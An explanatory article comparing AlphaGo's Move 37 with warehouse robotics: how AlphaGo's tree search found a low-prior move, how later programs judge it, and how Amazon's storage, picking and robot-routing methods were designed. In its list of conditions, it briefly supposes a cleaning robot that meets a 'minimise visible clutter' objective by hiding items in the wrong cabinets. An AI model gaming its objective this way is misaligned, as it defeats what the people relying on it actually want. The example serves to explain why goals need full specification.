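# Unexpected machine solutions in narrow domains: AlphaGo's Move 37, warehouse robotics, and what they say about trusting AI strategies

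## What is an unexpected machine solution?

An unexpected machine solution is a good answer to a well-defined task that a computer finds or carries out, but that looks strange or plainly wrong to the people watching. The best-known example is Move 37 in the second of five games of Go between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, played in Seoul on 10 March 2016. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, the Google laboratory that built AlphaGo, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the program's move broke so sharply with convention that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and took the match 4–1.

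A second example is an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where a reporter saw a box of Irish breakfast tea next to a board game next to a juicer. Quartz's *This company built one of the world’s most efficient warehouses* explains that workers put each item wherever there is room and scan both the item and the shelf, so a computer always has a record of where everything is. The shelves look messy, but the warehouse ships tens of thousands of products a day.

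AlphaGo's Move 37 and the warehouse robotics case differ in who was surprised and who thought of the solution, so they don't fit a single story in which a computer outdoes common sense.

### Basic terms

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board of 19 by 19 lines. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent surrounds and captures them. Each player tries to fence off more area, called territory, than the other. Players count lines from the nearest edge, so the edge is the first line and the tenth runs through the centre.

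A narrow domain is a task with fixed rules or limits and a stated goal, such as playing Go or routing the robots in one warehouse, but not running a company.

A system's objective is the quantity its designers have it maximise or minimise. For AlphaGo, this was the result of the game. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) scored a win as +1, a loss as −1 and every earlier step as 0, so a win by half a point counts as much as a win by thirty. For Amazon's warehouse robots, the key quantity to minimise is the distance they drive per item picked.

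A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. It can be one line that a person writes, such as "the robot with the longest trip goes first", or a neural network that takes a Go position and outputs a probability for each legal move.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward as it brings a mug closer to the sink and loses reward if it breaks the mug. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, a system improves by playing against versions of itself. AlphaGo's policy network first learned to imitate human experts, then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did.

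Tree search means looking ahead through possible sequences of moves and comparing where they lead. Silver and colleagues estimate that Go has about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, which makes roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible games. No computer can search them all, so a program has to cut the tree down. A policy makes the tree narrower by limiting the search to moves it rates as promising. Looking four moves ahead means 3.9 billion sequences with all 250 options at each move, but only 10,000 with ten candidates. A value estimate, which is the system's own estimate of how likely a position is to end well, makes the tree shallower. It lets the program stop after a few moves and score the position it has reached instead of playing on to the end.

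A value estimate can be wrong, since it is a forecast from the same system that picks the move. A checker is a procedure that reliably determines whether a proposed solution is good, without relying on the system's own estimate. The final count in a Go game is a checker. So is a proof verifier, a program that checks a mathematical proof line by line and rejects it if any step fails. When AlphaGo played Move 37, the only assessments available were the commentators' judgement and the program's value estimate, because the checker could not be used until the game was over.

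### Surprising to whom?

A solution is surprising only in relation to what someone expected, so "the machine did something nobody expected" can mean at least three things, depending on whose expectations are meant.

An unexpected solution can be one that was new to everyone. Hassabis claims this for AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches through computer code for better algorithms and that found, in his words, a "novel way to multiply matrices". (Matrices are grids of numbers, and multiplying them is a basic operation in nearly all modern neural networks.) Such claims are the hardest to establish, because they require that no one had ever written down or thought of the solution. Dharna and colleagues describe a case that came close. In 2022 researchers trained agents with M-FOS, a method that lets an agent influence how its opponents learn over many rounds of a game. The agents arrived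 at extortion strategies, in which one player ensures that it always gains more than the other from cooperating. The researchers had not expected this, but game theorists had described such strategies about a decade before. M-FOS did not draw on that work, so if the theorists had been slower, the same result would have been considered a discovery.

A solution can also be new to experts because they habitually ruled it out, even though it was legal and easy to see. In poker, for example, strong players with 100 dollars in the pot used to bet between 25 and 100 dollars, or perhaps 150. Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017, would sometimes bet around 10,000. Noam Brown, who led the work on Libratus, says in an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues that many top players had long ignored such "overbets" because they knew them as something bad players did for no reason.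 They had inferred that the move was bad because bad players made it. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games, so a professional who started today would probably find nothing odd in them.

Move 37 largely belongs here too. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge. Every serious player knows the shape. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's main developers, explains in the same collection that players learn to use it only on the third or fourth line, and AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Silver calls the move an idea from outside human knowledge of the game. Whether a familiar shape played one line higher is a new idea or just a broken rule depends partly on how different two moves must be to count as separate ideas. But his description is mostly about a rule that teachers passed on, and such a rule can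 be wrong for a long time if no strong player tests it.

Finally, a solution may look odd only to an outsider, as Amazon's shelves do. Quartz writes that they appear chaotic "to a casual observer", and adds that Amazon did not invent the method and already used some version of it in its early warehouses. A visitor's surprise reflects unfamiliarity with the method and gives no reason to think that a machine found something the people who run the warehouse had missed.

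If a machine's solution was new to everyone, it adds to what people know. If experts had avoided it out of habit, it also reveals something about the experts and gives a reason to look for other options they dismiss without trying.

### Found by the machine or designed by people

Where a solution came from is a separate question from who it surprised. Sometimes a machine finds the solution, and sometimes people design it and a computer carries it out. These cases can look alike from the outside because in both a computer issues instructions that no person on the spot could have worked out.

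The software that chooses what to pick in Amazon's robotic warehouses shows how much a human design can achieve. In these buildings, small robots carry shelves to workers, who take the items off. Allgor, Cezik and Chen (2023), in *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers*, describe how their team rewrote the algorithm that decides which unit to take from which shelf, and report that robots then drove 62% less per item. The algorithm runs more than a thousand times a day on a constantly changing list of orders, and nobody could predict which shelf it will send for at a given time next week. Even so, people expected the large improvement, because they wrote the rule, knew why it should work, and had concluded from a 2013 study that there was a lot to gain.

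A machine can find a solution without having trained itself, because people can write every line of a program and still not know the move it will play. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that his teachers told him computers were deterministic and so "could never do something new". He then worked on game programs with two parts, a search function that looks ahead and an evaluation function that scores each position, and together these "could find good moves all by themselves". Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same architecture.

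A more useful test is to ask which part of the solution was surprising and who supplied it. The surprising part of Amazon's shelves is the disorder, which is company policy and so came from people. At the Amazon centre in Reno, employees also chose a space where each item would fit, as Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *A place for EVERYTHING* reported. The retailer Coupang leaves that choice to software, and Inbound Logistics' *Random Stow or the Disorganized Warehouse?* describes a system that tells the worker or robot exactly which open bin to use. But people decided that unlike goods should share a shelf, so the surprising part still came from them. The surprising part of Move 37 is that it was on the fifth line, and no person told AlphaGo to play there.

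Many real systems combine human design with solutions found by a machine. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked on the traffic problem that arises when many robots share the same aisles. They kept an established planner, which computes a path for one robot at a time and makes each robot avoid the paths already planned. How well the planner works depends on the order in which it handles the robots. The researchers used reinforcement learning in a simulated warehouse to train a neural network to choose that order. The learned orders gave on average 25% more throughput (tasks completed in a given time) than the same planner with random orders. The network determined only the order, while people designed the planner and the reward and decided what the network would learn.

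### Four conditions

Go was unusually well suited to machine discovery. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) listed what makes a problem suitable for AI: a massive number of combinations to search, a clear objective, and either a lot of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), gives a similar list, in which a system must be able to start a new attempt, make a great many attempts, and receive a reward for the result. Four conditions, three of them close to items on these lists, help distinguish Go from less suitable tasks.

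1. The goal is fully stated. In Go, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss leaves nothing out. Household work is different: Dharna and colleagues point out that a robot with the objective of minimising visible clutter could hide things in the wrong cabinets. "Drive less per item" is not the whole goal of a warehouse either. Allgor and colleagues had to add constraints for shipping deadlines, for the limited space where half-picked orders wait, and for workers who would otherwise stand idle.

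2. An accurate simulator is cheap. The rules of Go are a perfect simulator of Go, and Silver and colleagues could draw 30 million training positions from as many separate games of self-play. A simulated warehouse is only a model of a floor with real robots on it. MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* reports that the team behind the traffic system found industrial simulations too inefficient for the job and built their own. Their results are therefore only as good as the match between that substitute and a working building.

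3. Results can be checked. This is a separate demand from stating the goal. Anyone can run two routing plans in a simulator, count the deliveries and keep the better one. Showing that no better plan exists is far harder, because the underlying path-finding problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. A checker may thus be able to confirm an improvement and still be unable to confirm an optimum.

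4. Mistakes can be undone. If Move 37 had been the blunder it looked like, AlphaGo would have lost a game and started another one two days later. When warehouse robots jam or collide, MIT News notes, a company may have to shut the whole building for hours while people sort the problem out by hand.

The last condition, that mistakes can be undone, differs from Karpathy's requirement that a system can start again, which concerns practice. A simulated warehouse can be reset however badly the robots have tangled, so a network can learn from thousands of failures. A real warehouse cannot be reset this way. A task can therefore be ideal for training even when a single bad decision in the real world is expensive. The traffic system comes close to this, since it learned quickly in simulation but, according to MIT News, is "still far away from real-world deployment". Hassabis and Karpathy did not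 need a condition about undoing mistakes because they were asking what a machine can learn to do well, but a warehouse manager needs one when deciding whether to switch the system on.

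## How did AlphaGo come to play Move 37?

AlphaGo used two estimates to choose its moves. The first, learned from human games, was how likely a strong human player was to make a given move. The second, learned mostly from self-play, was how likely the move was to lead to a win. AlphaGo's tree search chose Move 37 because the second estimate was high, even though the first was low.

The paper by Silver and colleagues describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Lee Sedol faced a later version. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that it worked in much the same way but had larger networks and a value network trained on better games. The settings below are those of the Fan Hui version.

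### What AlphaGo learned before the match

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's first network, a policy network, to predict the moves of strong human players. They used about 29 million positions from 160,000 games played on KGS, an online Go server. After three weeks, the network predicted the human's move in 57% of positions it had not seen before, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. Because this training rewarded matching human moves rather than winning, the network learned to give a probability near zero to any move that strong players never make, whether the move is bad or just unfashionable.

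The team then copied this network and improved the copy by self-play. After a day and about 1.3 million games, the copy beat the original more than 80% of the time. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the network did not look ahead.

AlphaGo's search nevertheless chose candidate moves using the weaker network, which was trained only to imitate human moves. The full program played better this way. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied range of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on a single best one.

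The team instead used the stronger network to train the value network, which takes a position and outputs a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). They first trained the value network on human games, but it memorised their results and did poorly on new games. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network could score well in training without learning to evaluate a position. Training it on self-play games, with only one position from each, nearly removed the problem.

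To produce those positions, the team had the imitation network play both sides up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one random legal move, and the self-play network finished the game for both sides. Each training example paired the position just after the random move with the game's final result. This matters for Move 37 because the value network learned how games ended after moves that a human might never play. For the version that played Lee, the training games came from the whole program, including its search, playing quickly against itself, and the team repeated the process several times.

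AlphaGo also had a small, fast policy for rollouts, which are rough games played from a given position to the end to see who wins. This policy predicted the human move only 24% of the time, but it needed two microseconds per move instead of the larger policy network's three milliseconds.

### How the search chose a move

During a game, AlphaGo ran a large number of simulations from the position on the board. Each simulation went through these steps:

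1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, does the same in the next position, and continues until it reaches the edge of the tree it has built so far.
2. It evaluates the position there in two ways. The value network gives a number, and a rollout gives a win or a loss. The two count equally.
3. It uses the result to update the average value and the visit count of every move along the path.
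4. Once a move has had more than about 40 visits, the program adds the position after it to the tree, and the imitation network gives a probability to each legal reply.

The score in the first step is the selection rule:

score = Q(s, a) + u(s, a)

u(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

- s is a position and a is a legal move in it.
- Q(s, a) is the average result of all simulations that went through the move, from the viewpoint of the player making it. It runs from −1 to +1, so 0 means a 50% chance of winning and 0.2 means 60%.
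- P(s, a) is the move's prior probability, which is the imitation network's estimate before any search.
- N(s, a) is the number of times the search has visited the move, and N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from that position.
- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. It was 5 in the Fan Hui version.
- u(s, a) is the resulting bonus.

The bonus is large for moves that humans like, so the search mostly follows human habits early on. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, so average results count for more as visits build up. Meanwhile, N(s) keeps growing, which slowly raises the bonus of every move the search has not visited.

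*Accelerating Monte–Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) illustrates how a rule of this kind divides its visits between two slot machines that each pay +1 or −1. One pays +1 in 60% of plays and the other in 40%, and both start with the same prior. The search never stops visiting the worse machine, but that machine's share of the visits falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the total number of simulations. With a hundred times as many simulations, its share falls to about a tenth of what it was.

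When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average value, because a move with only a few visits can have a high average by luck. If these two moves differed, the match version searched longer.

Silver and colleagues measured what each part contributed by running a tournament between different versions of the program. They used the Elo scale, on which a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. The full program on a single machine was rated 2,890, while the imitation network without search was rated 1,517. Search without the value network reached 2,416, and search without rollouts reached 2,177. Most of AlphaGo's strength thus came from testing the moves that the imitation network suggested. Without search, the program would have had almost no chance of playing Move 37.

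### A worked example with a prior of 0.0001

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not a record of AlphaGo's search in game two. For simplicity, the example leaves out rollouts, so every evaluation comes from the value network. It also leaves out a step in which the program rescales the priors before using them.

Suppose the search has run 100,000 simulations. One move has a prior of 0.4, and the search has visited it 50,000 times. Another has a prior of 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, and the search has never visited it. The square root of 100,000 is about 316, so the bonuses are:

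- Favoured move: 5 × 0.4 × 316 / 50,001 ≈ 0.013
- Rare move: 5 × 0.0001 × 316 / 1 ≈ 0.158

The rare move's bonus is now about twelve times as large as the favoured move's, although its prior is 4,000 times smaller. Whether the search tries it also depends on the Q values. The rare move has no average yet, so the program assumes a value of 0, which means an even game, and the move's score is its bonus, 0.158. The favoured move's score is its average plus 0.013, so the search will try the rare move if that average is below about 0.145, which corresponds to a 57% chance of winning.

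The better the favoured move looks, the longer the search takes to visit the rare one. The table assumes that the favoured move receives half of all visits.

| Average value of the favoured move | Chance of winning | Simulations before the rare move's first visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | about 8,000 |
| 0.10 | 55% | about 55,000 |
| 0.145 | 57% | about 100,000 |
| 0.30 | 65% | about 376,000 |

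Assuming 0 for untried moves therefore makes the search broader when the position is even and narrower when the program is already well ahead.

Suppose the rare move gets its first visit and the value network scores the resulting position at 0.30, a 65% chance of winning. The move's bonus halves to 0.079 because its visit count has gone from 0 to 1, but its total score rises to about 0.38. The favoured move is still at about 0.16, so the next two simulations go to the rare move. By the tenth visit the bonus has dropped to 0.014, and the score is nearly all average value. If the average stays near 0.30 as the search works through the opponent's replies, almost every new simulation goes to the rare move. After about 50,000 more simulations it is the most visited move, and AlphaGo plays it. If the search finds a strong reply, the average falls and later simulations go to other moves.

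A bad first evaluation has the opposite effect. If the value network had scored the position at −0.20, the rare move's score would have been −0.12, and the search would not have returned to it until about 1.9 million simulations had run. One misleading evaluation can therefore lead the search to neglect a good move. Rollouts increase this risk because a single rough game then counts for half of the first evaluation. The search treats the opponent's replies in the same way, which may partly explain why the program failed to anticipate Lee's Move 78 in game four.

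The prior of 0.0001 in this example is the real figure for Move 37. David Silver looked up the program's calculations after the game and reported a probability of one in ten thousand. This is the prior, P, the estimated chance that a human would play the move, though people sometimes repeat it as the chance that the move would work. The estimated chance of winning comes from Q. AlphaGo resigned when that estimate fell below 10%, so it would have resigned long before the estimate reached one in ten thousand.

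### The fifth-line shoulder hit

AlphaGo played black in game two. With move 36, Lee placed a stone on the fourth line on the right side of the board. AlphaGo answered with its shoulder hit on the fifth line.

Convention was against the move because it seemed to give away too much territory. A player who makes a shoulder hit expects the opponent to push along the edge, which gives the opponent some territory there and the player a wall of stones facing the centre. If the opponent pushes along the third line, each stone encloses two points below it, which players consider a fair exchange for the wall. Along the fourth line each stone encloses three points, which players had long thought too many. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, an account by a Go school, says that the move seemed to grant territory instead of limiting it.

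Michael Redmond, who holds the top professional rank of 9 dan, was commentating in English. He put the stone on his demonstration board and then took it off because he assumed that someone had entered the move wrongly. He later called the move "creative" and "unique". Fan Hui, who had been working with DeepMind since his own defeat, was also puzzled at first, then said "It's not a human move" and called it beautiful. Lee spent almost 15 minutes on his reply. After the game he said that he had never felt ahead.

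DeepMind's staff had information that the commentators lacked. Silver could look up the prior probability the program had assigned to Move 37, and Hassabis said after the game that the program's estimated chance of winning had been high from about the midway point, when professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead.

Move 167 in the same game also looked wrong, but for a simpler reason. It seemed to give Lee a chance to fight back, and commentators called it a blatant mistake. AlphaGo's objective doesn't include the margin of victory, so the program will choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. The professional An Younggil suggested that such a slack-looking move might be better read as a "declaration of victory". That explanation doesn't fit Move 37, which came early in the game, when AlphaGo had no safe lead to protect.

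### Did the move decide the game?

Hassabis writes that Move 37 "proved to be decisive" and that, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Go Magic says that the stone linked distant parts of the board, supported several weak groups and prepared later attacks.

Others who have studied the game are less impressed. An Younggil, who reviewed it soon afterwards, called the move "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit" but Lee's answer "exquisite", and he reserved the word "brilliant" for moves 151, 157 and 159. He also thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame. If he was right, Move 37 can't have settled the result. Hassabis's remark on the day that AlphaGo became confident around the midway point also fits badly with calling the move "decisive", because the game lasted 211 moves and its midpoint came long after Move 37.

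Analysis by stronger programs supports the doubts. KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play and is far stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. Its main developer reports that modern programs' estimate of who is winning hardly changes over Move 37 and the two or three moves after it. He adds that Lee's reply was fine and that both players had other moves about as good.

A strong program's estimate already assumes good play from both sides, so even the best available move leaves it roughly where it was, and only mistakes shift it much. A flat estimate is therefore no criticism of Move 37. But the alternatives scored about as well, so AlphaGo could have played a more ordinary move and been in much the same position, which counts against calling Move 37 "decisive". The stone may still have been useful a hundred moves later, as well-placed stones often are, but that doesn't show that AlphaGo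 would have lost without it. KataGo's score is also a value estimate and doesn't verify which move was best, but it comes from a program much stronger than either player in that game.

The developer also reports that a recent KataGo network, before any search, assigns Move 37 a probability of about 25%. AlphaGo's network, which had learned to predict human moves, gave it 0.01% in the same position. KataGo's network had learned from self-play. The move was therefore rare in human play but not hard to find for a program that had learned Go another way.

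According to the developer, the likely sequences after Move 37 are short and easy to see, with no sharp tactics to solve, so finding it didn't take deep calculation either. The hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves. On this account, AlphaGo needed search mainly because its priors came from people. The imitation network would almost never have suggested the move, so the search had to try it a first time before the value network could evaluate it.

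### What AlphaGo Zero relearned

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it the rules and a network with random settings, and it learned only by playing itself. A single network gave both a probability for every move and a value for the position. After each game, training moved the value closer to the actual result and the probabilities closer to the share of visits that each move had received in the search.

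In the 2016 version of AlphaGo, a move with a prior of 0.0001 kept that prior no matter how often the search found it good, because the imitation network did not learn from the search. In AlphaGo Zero, a move that the search visited often started with a higher prior in later games. The team also mixed random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the priors at the start of each search so that the program could occasionally try any legal move.

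After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match, using 4 of Google's specialised AI chips while the older version used 48. A larger version was trained for 40 days, and its network alone, with no search, had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the program that beat Fan Hui using search on 176 graphics processors. The network's first estimate now largely included judgements that had once needed that search.

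AlphaGo Zero is a useful comparison for Move 37 because it shows which human habits a program arrives at without seeing any human games. The clearest evidence comes from joseki, the standard corner sequences that players memorise because experience suggests they are fair to both sides. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tracked how often joseki appeared during the 72 hours of training. The program found five that are common in professional play, including the small avalanche. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play and in which a player enters the corner at the point three lines from both edges. It later found a new variation and played that more often, and by the end of training it favoured several variations that professionals had not known.

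Google DeepMind (2017) described this as accumulating "thousands of years of human knowledge" in a few days. AlphaGo Zero did not learn in the order humans do, though. Beginners learn early about ladders, simple capturing chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. Its play also remained closer to human play than its reputation suggests. The first choice of the network trained for 40 days matched the professional's move in 51% of positions, compared with 54% for a network the team had trained on human games to predict such moves.

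These results partly support human tradition. Nobody showed AlphaGo Zero the small avalanche, so its appearance is some evidence that the sequence is more than a custom. The program also replaced some traditional sequences, but this is weaker evidence against tradition, because a sequence can be popular in self-play without being good. After 10 hours of training, the program's most frequent corner sequence was a weak one that it later dropped. Its later choices deserve more trust because the program that made them won 100–0, but that result tested the whole program and not any single corner sequence.

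## How surprising are the solutions used in robotic warehouses?

None of the solutions used in robotic warehouses contradicted expert opinion as openly as Move 37 did. Warehouse operators must decide where to store each item, which shelf to pick it from and how to route the robots. People found the storage and picking solutions and could explain why they worked. Only in routing has a learning system added something its designers had not written down, and the detailed evidence for that comes from simulation.

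### Where to store an item

Amazon's mixed shelves result from a method called random stow. Quartz reports that a shipment of 50 tubes of toothpaste may end up in 50 different places. Scattering items this way saves travel, as a simplified model of a warehouse shows.

Suppose the warehouse is a single aisle forming a 400-metre loop, and a picker, the worker who collects items, is standing at a random point on it. She can walk either way, so nothing is more than 200 metres from her. If all the toothpaste is in one place, the distance to it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200 metres, so it averages 100 metres. If workers scatter n tubes at random around the loop, the average distance to the nearest one is 200 / (n + 1) metres.

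| Places with toothpaste | Average distance to the nearest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 m |
| 4 | 40 m |
| 9 | 20 m |
| 19 | 10 m |
| 50 | about 4 m |

The first few places save the most. Going from one place to nine cuts the walk by 80 metres, and the next 41 places save only another 16. As customers buy the tubes, the walk gets longer again, so the benefit depends on regular restocking.

The saving comes mostly from spreading the tubes out, not from randomness. If workers placed the 50 tubes at even intervals of 8 metres, the average distance would be 2 metres. Random placement adds about 2 metres to that but requires no planning. If workers put the whole box into one randomly chosen space, the average goes back to 100 metres. This helps explain why Batt and Gallino (2018), in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, state that neither fixed nor random storage has an inherent advantage in how far pickers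 travel.

Random stow also saves space. A warehouse with fixed places has to keep room for the largest stock of each product. If it holds 1,000 products whose stocks vary independently between 0 and 100 units, it needs 100,000 spaces. But the total stock averages 50,000 units and rarely goes above about 52,000, because some products run low while others are plentiful. A warehouse that allows any item anywhere therefore needs little more than half the room. The saving is smaller in practice because real stocks aren't independent, and many products peak together before Christmas. Random stow also makes returns easier to store, since a returned dress can go into any gap. Batt and Gallino note that online clothing shops commonly get 20 to 30 percent of their sales back.

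The drawback is that a picker who reaches the right shelf still has to find the item on it. Batt and Gallino measured the effect on picking time at an online clothing retailer's Californian warehouse, using 2.4 million picks by 526 workers. The pickers walked between racks whose sections held an average of 47 different garments each, and an average pick took 49 seconds. The expected pick time rose 16%, from about 43 seconds at a sparse rack with 9 garments per foot to 50 seconds at a dense one with 22. Each extra foot of walking added 0.21 seconds, so the extra 7 seconds of searching took as long as walking about 10 metres. On the 400-metre loop, storing an item in 50 places instead of one saves 96 metres of walking, or roughly 66 seconds at the same pace.

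The full slowdown from mixing products is probably more than 16%, because the study compared fuller mixed racks with emptier mixed racks, not with single-product shelves, which need no searching. But practice removed much of the slowdown, although it did not make pickers noticeably faster at walking. One more garment per foot added about 1.5 seconds to a new picker's time and only 0.2 seconds to a very experienced picker's.

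In a robotic warehouse, spreading the stock saves travel time for the robots instead of the workers. The worker at the station still has to search for the item. Batt and Gallino did not study a robotic warehouse, so their percentages may not carry over to one.

People worked all this out without a learning system, and Amazon was mixing its stock long before it bought Kiva Systems, the maker of its robots, in 2012. The founder of another robotics company told Quartz that the share of warehouses using the method had grown from about 20% to about 50% in twenty years. By then, the method was unlikely to surprise anyone in the trade.

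*Stowage Decisions in Multi-Zone Storage Systems* (Yuan, Cezik and Graves, 2017) examines how widely to spread stock across a building's zones when each zone can pick only a limited number of items per shift. If all of a popular product is in one zone, that zone can fall behind while workers elsewhere have too little to do. Sending each delivery to a random zone doesn't reliably prevent this, because a product that arrives in large, infrequent batches will still be mostly in one zone.

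Yuan and colleagues simulated eight policies with six zones and 100 products. Two balanced the work well, one by splitting each delivery between two zones and the other by sending it to the zone with the lowest expected workload. The splitting policy draws on research on factories that Graves and a colleague published in 1995. They found that plants that can each make a few products can do nearly as well as plants that can make everything, if the overlaps link the plants into a chain. As on the loop, a little spreading brings most of the benefit, and each further split means more boxes to open and sort.

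### Which shelf to fetch

When 50 shelves hold the same toothpaste, the software has to choose which shelf a robot should bring. Allgor and colleagues explain in the *INFORMS Journal on Applied Analytics* how Amazon redesigned how its software chooses.

A trip includes the drive to the shelf, the drive to the worker and the drive to an open space where the robot leaves the shelf afterwards. The distance that a robot drives per item is

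distance per item = distance per trip / items picked per trip

If a worker takes three items from the same shelf instead of one, the travel per item on a 120-metre trip falls from 120 metres to 40. Amazon's researchers call the number of items per trip "pile-on", and their main aim was to raise it.

The original picking software worked on one order at a time and looked for all the items in that order. Suppose that shelf A and shelf B each hold one box of tea, one board game and one juicer, and that three customers have placed these orders:

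- Order 1: tea and a game
- Order 2: tea and a juicer
- Order 3: a game and a juicer

If the software handles the orders one by one, a robot brings shelf A for order 1 and shelf B for order 2. Shelf A then has only its juicer left and shelf B only its game, so order 3 needs another trip from each, making four trips for six items. If the software considers the orders together, a robot can bring shelf A once, for order 1 and the juicer in order 2, and shelf B once for everything else, so the same six items take two trips.

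The better plan leaves order 2 half-picked until shelf B arrives. Amazon keeps such orders on a wall of small shelves, one shelf per order, until the remaining items come in. If workers begin 1,000 multi-item orders an hour, for example, and each stays incomplete for 30 minutes, the wall needs 500 shelves. When the wall is full, items for further orders have nowhere to go and picking slows down, which is known as gridlock. The software therefore has to balance maximising the number of items per trip against completing orders already begun.

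The version the team replaced worked in two steps. It selected the orders due soonest, regardless of how easy they were to pick, and then matched each item to whichever shelf seemed to require the least work at that moment. A shelf might have held several items for orders due slightly later, but the first step had already excluded those orders. The second step also took the easiest items first, so efficiency started high and then dropped because the awkward items were left until enough new orders arrived.

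The redesigned algorithm chooses orders and shelves together. Written out in full, the problem has about 3.8 million variables and 7.6 million constraints, and the program has roughly a minute to produce a schedule. The researchers broke the problem into smaller ones:

1. The program works out how many items each storage zone and each packing route can handle.
2. It picks a small set of shelves that cover the orders due over the next few hours.
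3. It drafts a schedule for about the next 15 minutes.
4. It looks for improvements close to that draft.

The robots follow the schedule for one minute, and then the program runs again with the latest orders. No one approves or overrides the schedule.

This is operations research, the use of mathematics to plan complex operations. People write down the goal and the limits, and a general-purpose solver looks for the best plan within them. The solver finds each schedule, but the system does not learn from experience. People also settled the main trade-off. Giving the program a longer list of orders usually raises items per trip, but it also keeps orders on the wall for longer. The researchers calculated the curve that relates the two, and Amazon's business teams picked a point on it.

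The team tested the algorithm in simulation in 2015 and in a few warehouses in 2016, and by 2017 it was ready for general use. It now runs in all of Amazon's robotic warehouses in North America, more than 50 in total. Amazon left out a second part of the design, which would have assigned shelves to workstations, because its technology teams did not want to replace two systems at once.

If the average trip had stayed the same length, the 62% cut in driving per item would mean workers took about 2.6 times as many items from each shelf. Amazon needed 31% fewer robots for the same work, which saved it half a billion dollars between 2017 and 2020. The number of robots fell less than the driving distance, probably because robots also wait at stations and carry shelves to the workers who refill them, and the new algorithm changed neither.

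These figures come from Amazon and compare the new method with a simple predecessor. They show how much room for improvement the old method left, but not how close the new one is to the best possible. The main measure covers only robot travel and leaves out other effects, such as injuries to workers.

Someone at a picking station might still find the schedule odd, since it starts orders that the shelf in front of her can't complete. But the idea is familiar from everyday errands, such as shopping for three neighbours by taking all their milk from the fridge at once and sorting the bags at home.

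Machine learning has a smaller part in this decision so far. Amii, a Canadian AI institute, worked with Attabotics, a company whose robots fetch bins from a three-dimensional grid. The researchers trained a model to choose between bins holding the same product by predicting which would be quickest to fetch, given what the other robots were doing. They trained it mostly in simulators, which could run thousands of trips in the 45 seconds a real robot needed for one. Amii reports that throughput rose by more than the 25% Attabotics had hoped for, but the company did not release the figures, and the project was still at the research stage. Even a large gain here would come from better forecasts of travel time, because people had already decided that the robots should fetch the fastest bin.

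### How to keep the robots out of each other's way

Researchers call the routing problem multi-agent path finding. In its standard form the floor is a grid, and at each time step every robot either moves to a neighbouring square or waits. Two robots may not occupy the same square at once or swap squares, because swapping would make them collide. In the "lifelong" version, which is closer to a warehouse, a robot gets a new destination as soon as it reaches its current one. The work never ends, so researchers judge a method by its throughput.

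Prioritised planning, the method behind the planner that Zheng and colleagues kept, plans a path for one robot at a time, and each robot must avoid the paths already planned. Li, Tinka and colleagues, some of them from Amazon Robotics, warn in *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* (2020) that planning for the robots in a bad order can produce poor routes, or none at all even where a solution exists.

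When robots plan their routes one at a time, the order can determine whether they all reach their destinations. For example, robot A may be at the end of a dead-end aisle one robot wide and have to leave, while robot B is at the entrance and has to reach A's square. If B plans first, it drives straight in and A has no way out. If A plans first, it drives out while B moves aside, and then B goes in.

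Two robots can be put in only two orders, but ten can be put in 3.6 million, and 120 in about 7 × 10^198. A planner can't test them all, so it usually picks an order at random or applies a simple rule, such as letting the robot with the longest trip go first.

Li and colleagues simplified the problem differently. Their planner removes collisions only within a limited time window, lets the robots move a few steps, and then plans again. Plans for the distant future are of little use because new tasks will change them. In simulation, this worked with up to 1,000 robots.

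Zheng and colleagues used the same rolling scheme. Before each round, their neural network receives each robot's shortest route to its upcoming destinations, calculated as if the other robots were not there, and builds a priority list one robot at a time. The planner then finds paths for the next 20 time steps, the robots carry out the first five, and the network produces a new list.

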